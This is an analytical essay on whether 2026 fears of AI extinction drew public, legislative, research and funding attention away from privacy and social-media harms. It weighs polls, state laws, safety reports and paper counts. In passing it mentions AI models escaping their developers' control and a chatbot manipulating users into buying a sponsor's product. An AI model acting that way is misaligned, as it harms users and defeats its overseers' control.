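In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that his post drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's post when he left OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's when he left Anthropic in February 2026. One person can account for many views, but even if each of Coxon's readers saw the post ten times, it would have reached more than 10 million people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic, as millions discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction.

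The argument was old, so the audience must have changed. Lichtenberg thinks anger about data centres had prepared people for it. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey he cites, 64% said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity prices. Lambert (2026) argues in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that the public was not receptive to earlier warnings, but that the Hugging Face incident and AI's mathematical breakthroughs had changed this by September.

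According to Lichtenberg, a present harm helped draw attention to a future one, because people already annoyed with AI companies about their electricity bills were more willing to believe that the companies were reckless in other ways. This supports the view that worries about the same technology reinforce each other. In this case, though, the added attention went to extinction risk, and it is less clear that privacy received any in return.

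Lichtenberg also considers a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade" described by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Hearing a claim often makes it seem plausible, so people repeat it. True claims can spread this way as well as false ones. The resulting worry may also fade once people stop repeating the claim, in which case any displacement would be brief.

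Several pollsters surveyed Americans in the following weeks. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned, and that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed since March. The second result counts against the displacement claim, because weeks of intense talk about extinction had not made people less worried about AI's effects on their own lives.

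Extinction had become a common worry, but not the main one. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans*, from the same month, described the public as hopeful about scientific advances but concerned about jobs.

The total could have stayed at 53% while its parts changed, for example if concern about jobs rose and concern about privacy fell by the same amount. Asking the April question about privacy again would be much more informative.

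Pollsters could also compare political groups. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals were concerned about this in 2023 and 61% in September 2026. Among conservatives, the figure barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If worry is finite, liberals' concern about privacy should have fallen relative to conservatives' over the same period. A survey that had asked both groups about privacy in both years could check this. Liberals and conservatives also reacted to different governments and scandals, so the test would be imperfect, but it would be better than comparing national totals.

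### The missing count of privacy stories

Evidence on news coverage in September is even thinner. Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post* (2026) calls the coverage a "tidal wave" but gives no number of articles. Nobody seems to have published a count of privacy or social media stories for the same weeks or for the 2023 peak, so the most direct evidence on whether extinction news replaces platform news is still missing.

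A simple count of stories before and after Coxon's post would mislead. Meta's settlement with most American states came on 26 August, about two weeks before the post, so coverage of social media was bound to fall from that peak in September anyway. New Mexico's $25 billion privacy penalty against Meta in October would have pushed the count up again. Someone looking only at the count could wrongly attribute both the fall and the rise to talk of extinction.

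Comparing outlets would avoid much of this problem. The Meta settlement was news everywhere, but some newspapers covered Coxon for weeks and others stopped within days. If extinction stories crowd out privacy stories, the newspapers that gave Coxon the most space should have cut their privacy coverage the most, compared with the same weeks a year earlier. The database that Allaham and colleagues used could supply the articles if the search included privacy stories that never mention AI.

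## Does it take room from platform harms in law, funding and research?

To find out whether officials, scientists and donors have turned away from platforms, a critic has to look for work on platforms that an institution dropped or turned down in favor of advanced AI. Surveys of public concern can't show this. The records are better here than for news coverage, because bills have sponsors and dates, and papers have authors.

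### What AI safety bodies leave out

Governments requested the International AI Safety Report, a review of research, after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. The first edition, from January 2025, covered privacy, bias, copyright and environmental damage along with the dangers of advanced AI. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), leaves out those four subjects and covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do.

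This is the closest any of these bodies comes to displacement, since one edition covered privacy and the next dropped it. But Bengio and colleagues say they want to complement other assessments that consider privacy and fairness, including the work of a new United Nations scientific panel on AI. If the panel does that work well, the subject will only have moved to another body. The first edition was also about general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of tasks, so it offered little to someone worried about a data broker selling phone locations.

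The second edition still has chapters on manipulation and on risks to human autonomy. Its scope therefore includes a chatbot that talks users into buying a sponsor's product, but not software that only ranks posts or places ads.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of more than 100 people in May, has a similar limit. It covers technical research on general-purpose AI and excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. By the same reasoning, it excludes most feeds and ad auctions. Self-driving cars have their own engineers and regulators, so their exclusion doesn't suggest that they have lost attention. Whether feeds have lost attention depends on who else is working on them.

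AI companies divide the risks in much the same way. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, reports that their published safety frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most don't require the company to act if a model discriminates. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. Nvidia's framework sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee for review.

### Britain's change of name

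In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would study how people might use AI to make weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit crimes, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted critics including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society.

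Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, replied that the institute had never centred on those subjects. In his written statement (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), he said that his department deals with bias elsewhere, for example through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. If he was right, the renaming cut very little work on those subjects. The critics could still reply that the institute might have taken on a broader remit under its old, broader name, and that it now won't.

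The government gave national security, crime and economic growth as its reasons for dropping the word "safety". On the same day, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to look for ways to use AI in public services. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's remarks resembled American calls not to be risk-averse about AI. Kyle did mention that AI models could themselves become dangerous, but a government preoccupied with extinction would probably have kept the word. The change looks more like the work of ministers who wanted investment and a tough line on crime.

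The new remit includes fraud, but the institute studies how criminals use AI, not Meta's decision to keep selling ad space to advertisers it suspects of running scams. The institute did not work on platforms under its old name either, so the change of remit did not cause the neglect of platform harms.

### What a frontier AI law covers

Laws on frontier AI also have narrow definitions. The best-known example is California's SB-53, written by state senator Scott Wiener. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53*, 2025).

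The definitions, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reprints, leave out nearly everything a platform does to its users. The law applies to a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ calculations and its makers designed it to produce many kinds of output. A model that chooses ads, such as Meta's GEM, probably fails the second condition however large it is. The law is also mainly about "catastrophic risk", which has two parts:

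- a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property
- the model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

Victims of scam ads on Meta probably lose far more than $1 billion a year, but the law doesn't cover those losses because they come from thousands of separate scams run by people. The law would apply if a frontier model defrauded the public of $1 billion in one operation with nobody supervising it. A feed that made a million teenagers slightly more depressed would also fall outside the law, because there would be no single incident.

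New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is similar, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted while the bill was awaiting the governor's signature. Neither law was meant to protect people's data. That omission matters only if no other law protects it, so the useful comparison is with the other bills that the same legislatures considered.

### Privacy and platform bills in the same sessions

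California's legislators passed a "flurry of privacy bills" and a batch of AI bills in a session that ran into the night of 12 September 2025, according to Mondaq. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. Perkins Coie's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Signs Seven New Data Privacy Laws* reports that he also signed seven bills on privacy, social media and age checks that season and vetoed one social media bill.

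Some of these laws deal directly with the practices Zuboff describes. One requires web browsers to offer a setting that tells every website not to sell the user's data. Californians previously had to ask each site separately. ETCentric's *Three New California Laws Strengthen Consumer Data Privacy* (2025) reports that the requirement takes effect in 2027. Another law, described by Wilson Sonsini (2025), bans the collection and sale of personal information from people at or near family planning centres.

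The main bills had different sponsors and different fates:

| Measure | Sponsors | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Wiener | Safety plans and incident reports for frontier AI | Signed, September 2025 |
| AB 566, California | Lowenthal | One browser setting to opt out of data sales | Signed, October 2025 |
| AB 56, California | Bauer-Kahan | Health warnings on social media | Signed, October 2025 |
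| RAISE Act, New York | Gounardes and Bores | Similar to SB 53 | Signed, December 2025 |
| Warning-label law, New York | Gounardes and Rozic | Health warnings for under-18s on addictive platforms | Signed, December 2025 |
| AB 1355, California | Several, including Wiener | Privacy of location data | Failed, February 2026 |
| AB 1709, California | Lowenthal | No addictive features for under-16s | Legislature passed it, August 2026 |

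New York's warning-label law covers sites with features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. The label must appear for 10 seconds when a young user logs on, for 30 seconds after three hours of use, and every hour after that, according to the New York State Assembly's *Sen. Gounardes and Assemblywoman Rozic's Bill to Require Warning Labels*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in the same month as RAISE. The Washington Examiner's *New York to require 'warning labels' for social media* reported the two as a single law.

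California went further in 2026. An April version of AB 1709 would have stopped anyone under 16 from having an account on a platform with an addictive feed, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026). The final version instead bars platforms from offering addictive features to users under 16. Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, reports that the state senate passed it 39 to 0 on 31 August. LAist (2026) noted that Newsom had already expressed support. *California passes slate of bills advancing child online-safety push* (Dinzeo, 2026) describes other bills from the same session on privacy, age checks and penalties for platforms that harm children.

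Legislation on both frontier AI and platforms is growing. The same two legislatures passed both kinds of law in the same months, and a governor who signs both has not given up one for the other. But legislators cast these votes before the surge of extinction talk in September 2026, so their 2027 sessions will be a better test of its effect.

Most of the laws that passed protect children or let adults opt out. AB 1355, which covered location data, failed, as did California's and Colorado's 2025 proposals to ban personalised pricing. If something crowded out stronger privacy protection for adults, concern about children is at least as likely a cause as concern about superintelligence. Legislators find it easy to vote for children's safety bills, and those bills take up time in the same committee hearings.

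### Whether the sponsors changed subject

AI safety could still have displaced platform harms in the work of individual legislators. A senator who once wrote privacy bills might have moved to AI safety because it brought more publicity or donations.

Wiener doesn't fit this description. Bill Sponsor's *Scott D. Wiener* lists him as a cosponsor of AB 1355, the location bill. It failed in the Assembly, where Wiener, as a senator, has no vote. The same page shows that an unrelated bill on railway electricity failed there on the same day, which suggests that both missed a deadline and that nobody singled out AB 1355.

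In March 2026, six months after SB 53 became law, Wiener was promoting a bill to stop dominant platforms such as Google and Apple from favouring their own products. The bill's supporters included Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action (Courthouse News, 2026), a group that had also sponsored SB 53 (California Legislature, 2025). The group campaigned for rules on frontier AI and then for rules on platform monopolies, which is the remedy Doctorow favours.

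The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, also worked on both subjects. In February 2025, they announced the Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation for All Act. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes, AMs Bores & Rozic Announce New Social Media Safety Legislation* (2025) explains that the bill would let users of any age turn off feed personalisation, autoplay and notifications. New York had already restricted addictive feeds for children, and Bores argued that "adults can be addicted too". The bill comes close to the no-profile test because it would let people keep using a platform without letting it use data about them to order their feed.

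None of these legislators stopped working on platform harms to pursue frontier AI. But sponsoring a bill takes little effort, and a legislator can sponsor 20 bills while spending most of the session negotiating over two. Better evidence would be how Bores and Gounardes divided their time, or testimony from a colleague who asked for help with a privacy bill and was told that RAISE had to come first.

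The Illinois General Assembly's *Senate AI and Social Media* shows that a single committee receives bills on AI, social media, location privacy and surveillance. Its hearing time is limited, so time spent on frontier AI is unavailable for location privacy. Someone could count the hearings each subject received before and after 2023. If privacy bills began to wait longer as AI bills arrived, that would be evidence of displacement, but the AI bills would have to be sorted first, since many concern deepfakes or data centres rather than catastrophe.

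### Lobbying, growth and broken regulators

Congress has passed nothing comparable. In April 2026, PYMNTS's *California Escalates Pressure on Big Tech with Litigation-Driven Child Safety Bill* described federal efforts on child safety as stalled while states took the lead. Congress was failing to pass a general privacy law long before talk of superintelligence, so that failure needs another explanation.

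Industry opposition is an obvious obstacle to laws on platform harms. By 2023, technology groups had challenged child-safety laws in California, Utah, Arkansas, Texas and Florida, according to the Insurance Journal (2023). One of them, the trade association NetChoice, called New York's approach unconstitutional. Sen. Gounardes complained of "Big Tech spending big to protect their bottom line" as his first two children's bills neared a vote (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes*, 2024). Both became law, but lobbying still makes each bill slower and more expensive to pass.

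Opposition weakened SB 53 as well. To satisfy opponents, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. This counts against the view that the industry welcomes AI safety law as a distraction, because some of the industry evidently wanted a weaker bill. It also means that privacy and AI safety campaigners in Sacramento had some of the same opponents.

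The wish for economic growth is another rival cause. It featured heavily in Britain's reasons for renaming its institute, and the European Commission has proposed changes to EU data protection law as part of a drive to make European companies more competitive. If those changes weaken people's control over their data, the pressure for them will have come from people who think Europe regulates too much, many of whom dislike talk of extinction as much as talk of privacy.

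Technology journalist Karl Bode (2026) argues in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that the coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation hid a deadlier fact, that "our public interest regulators no longer function". He complains that the coverage hardly used words such as "corruption" and "deregulation". In his view, software companies are dangerous because unethical people run them and nobody is left to stop them.

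Bode's claim about regulators is too broad. State attorneys general had just won a large settlement from Meta, and the European Commission was pursuing both Meta and TikTok. His claim is better supported for federal agencies. For instance, the FTC's case against General Motors ended in an order with no fine.

He also dismisses the fear of AI as a belief that software will become conscious, but the usual argument about misaligned goals doesn't depend on consciousness.

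He argues that regulators stopped working because politicians and companies weakened them, and that the public doesn't notice because the press is busy with extinction. The first cause has nothing to do with superintelligence. An agency that had lost its staff or its will to enforce the law would not get them back if every newspaper dropped the subject. The second is a claim that stories about extinction displace other news, and testing it would require counting stories on deregulation.

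### What researchers publish

Some critics also say that AI safety has taken over research. Silva collected 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences and had a language model sort them by subject. The "safety" category covered research on misuse, loss of control and similar dangers from highly capable systems, including work to understand or align those systems. The "ethics" category covered research on harms to people, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

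| Papers accepted | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |

Silva argues that safety has overshadowed ethics, and safety did overtake it in 2025. But the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled from 2020 to 2025, while the conferences as a whole nearly tripled in size. If ethics had kept its 2020 share, there would have been about 920 ethics papers in 2025 instead of 1,213.

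At the seven conferences on machine learning and language that publish most of the field's work, however, ethics had fallen to 4.2% of papers by 2025, against 6.4% for safety. A critic could fairly say that ethics is losing ground where it would most influence the people who build AI.

But the critic can call this displacement only by showing that the safety papers replaced ethics papers. Most of them probably replaced other technical work. Nearly three-quarters are about what happens inside a model, how to attack it, or how to train it to behave. Without safety research, someone who enjoys those problems would be more likely to work on making models faster than to study housing discrimination. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling models, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks, so most of the growth was in subjects not closely related to the warnings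 that reach newspapers. ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022 is a likely cause of much of the growth. The sharpest rise came between 2023 and 2024, when the number of safety papers went from 160 to 580.

These figures are also a poor measure of research on platforms. Over the six years, Silva counted 949 ethics papers on privacy and 27 on surveillance and policing. Many privacy papers in this field are about mathematical ways to protect the records used to train a model, and these methods would not restrict data brokers. None of Silva's 20 categories of ethics research is about recommender systems or advertising.

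The model sorted by title and abstract alone, so it made some errors. In a sample, a human reviewer agreed with the first model in 73% of the cases where a second model gave a different answer. Errors of that size could change the year in which safety overtook ethics, but they couldn't produce a 38-fold increase.

### Two groups of researchers who rarely work together

If ethics researchers were leaving for safety, the two fields should share many authors. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers from both fields and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Five or fewer co-author links connected a safety researcher to only 16.9% of ethics researchers, compared with 21.5% if the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random.

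Roytburg and Miller don't try to settle the displacement claim, but they think the dispute over it helps explain the divide. Their data count against one version of the claim, that safety recruits its staff from ethics, because people who changed sides would tend to bring their old co-authors with them.

The headline figure may overstate the divide. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both fields. Some may have moved from bias to superintelligence, which is the shift the critics have in mind. Others may have moved the opposite way, or written about making models both fair and secure. Roytburg and Miller could check which subject each of these authors published on first. If far more moved from ethics to safety than the reverse, that would be the best evidence yet of displacement in research.

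They also emphasise that the links between safety and ethics researchers depend on a few well-connected people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-authorship paths between the two groups. But the figure is still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, so most of this concentration comes from how co-authorship works in general.

### What companies choose to study

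Corporate researchers matter here because they can see how people use the products. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from six American universities and five companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. It searched titles and abstracts for subjects where AI already causes trouble, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers mentioned any of these.

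The subjects closest to Zuboff's are rarer still. After dividing credit for joint papers, Strauss and colleagues counted 22 on how AI influences people's behaviour, none of which dealt with addiction or attachment to chatbots. Another 21 mentioned advertising, marketing or hiring. That is about one paper in 240.

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology, their term for a focus on existential risk. They argue that research on alignment and testing grew out of the fear of extinction, and that seeing the model as the source of danger draws attention away from how companies deploy it.

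Their evidence is better for the commercial cause than for the ideological one. A company that studies whether its chatbot is addictive may produce a document that a plaintiff's lawyer can read to a jury, as Meta's internal research showed, so it has a reason to avoid such studies. It has no such reason to avoid studying whether the chatbot could help make a weapon, since nobody has sued over that. The evidence for the ideological cause is mainly where the ideas came from, which is weaker because researchers in many fields keep using a method long after they forget the worry that inspired it.

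The universities' figure is a problem for both explanations. Academics don't sell chatbots, and only some of them fear extinction, yet they neglected these subjects almost as much. Strauss and colleagues suggest one reason is that companies keep the records of how people use their products. Without access to the conversations, scientists can't measure how often they lead to dependence. Giving outside researchers that data would help, whatever the companies' motives.

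The study doesn't measure how much companies research their feeds and ads, because it included only papers that used terms such as "language model" or "transformer". It also undercounts Meta's research, because Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from the company's website. Platform harms are neglected, most likely because of fear of lawsuits and lack of data, and possibly also because of concern about extinction.

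*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández et al., 2024) compares the harms that studies have documented with those that influential governance initiatives discuss. It finds a "visibility gap", in which the studies describe a wide range of effects on people and the environment while the initiatives concentrate on hypothetical ones.

The comparison shows that officials overlook some documented harms, but not that they would have noticed those harms without the warnings about AI. Governments neglected many well-documented harms before those warnings began. To show displacement, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues would need earlier drafts or agendas that included the documented harms and later versions that dropped them. The two editions of the International AI Safety Report come closest to this, but even there the editors pointed to another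 body that was supposed to take over the work.

### Where the money comes from

Displacement is harder to trace in grants than in bills because it would show up in rejected applications, which foundations seldom publish.

Comparing total funding for privacy and AI safety would exaggerate how much AI safety takes from privacy. Suppose a foundation that gives privacy groups $10 million a year becomes worried about superintelligence, so it cuts their funding to $7 million and gives AI safety $5 million. Meanwhile, a new donor who made a fortune from AI and cares only about extinction gives AI safety $50 million. AI safety now receives $55 million and privacy groups $7 million, but only $3 million of the AI safety money came from privacy groups' funding.

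Some funding for work on present harms has survived. Grunewald found two large foundations still funding it during the alarm of 2023. Strauss and colleagues thank the Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation for supporting their study, which criticises the attention given to existential risk. Silva did most of the work for her sharp attack on AI safety research on a fellowship from Black in AI Safety & Ethics.

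Roytburg and Miller regret that the two fields have separate funding streams, because this discourages researchers from working together. But the separation also makes it less likely that a grant to one field came out of the other's budget, which slightly eases the concern about displacement.

AI safety and work on platform harms can compete for the same people even when their donors are separate. Researchers could measure this directly by surveying young engineers about where they apply for jobs and what they would do if AI safety were not hiring. The surveys would also have to cover technology companies, which hire far more engineers than either field.

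### The Center for Humane Technology

The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigned against feeds designed to hold attention, did move from platforms to advanced AI. Tristan Harris, who worked on design ethics at Google before co-founding the organisation, has explained why. Many people know him from *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about such feeds.

In an April 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Harris recalls that friends at AI laboratories called him in January 2023 to say that a great leap in capabilities was coming and that the race between companies was out of control. "I wasn't wanting to switch into it," he says. He first thought that a thousand people must already be working on AI safety, but he came to believe that their policy papers weren't leading to action. He and his co-founder, Aza Raskin, interviewed 100 leading people in AI and turned the results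 into a talk, *The AI Dilemma*, which they took to New York, Washington and San Francisco.

Harris had once made the opposite complaint. In about 2015, he attended a conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. He was frustrated that they were obsessed with a hypothetical AI while ignoring "a big runaway AI here right now", meaning social media. He now thinks he was wrong about how quickly AI would improve.

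This is displacement, because *The AI Dilemma* took time that Harris and Raskin could have spent on social media feeds. They were unusually hard to replace, since few critics of social media had reached as large an audience. But public talk of extinction didn't cause the move, because the calls came two months before the Future of Life Institute's open letter, from people who had seen what the next models could do. If the callers were right, Harris may have put his time to better use.

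He hasn't abandoned the old subject either. In another interview that month, also transcribed by The Singju Post, he discusses superintelligence but also argues against infinite scroll and blames autoplay for much of the damage that social media does. He agrees that ending autoplay would take a rule, since any company that gave it up alone would lose users to rivals. He applies the same reasoning to AI laboratories, which he thinks release models too quickly for fear of falling behind.

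The campaign against feeds did not collapse after Harris turned to AI. New York passed its first children's online safety laws in 2024, Common Sense Media kept sponsoring bills, and dozens of states sued Meta. Comparing the Center's budgets and staff lists from before and after January 2023 would show how much of its own effort moved to AI, but not whether New York's laws would have passed a year sooner, or covered adults as well, if Harris had spent that time working on them in Albany.
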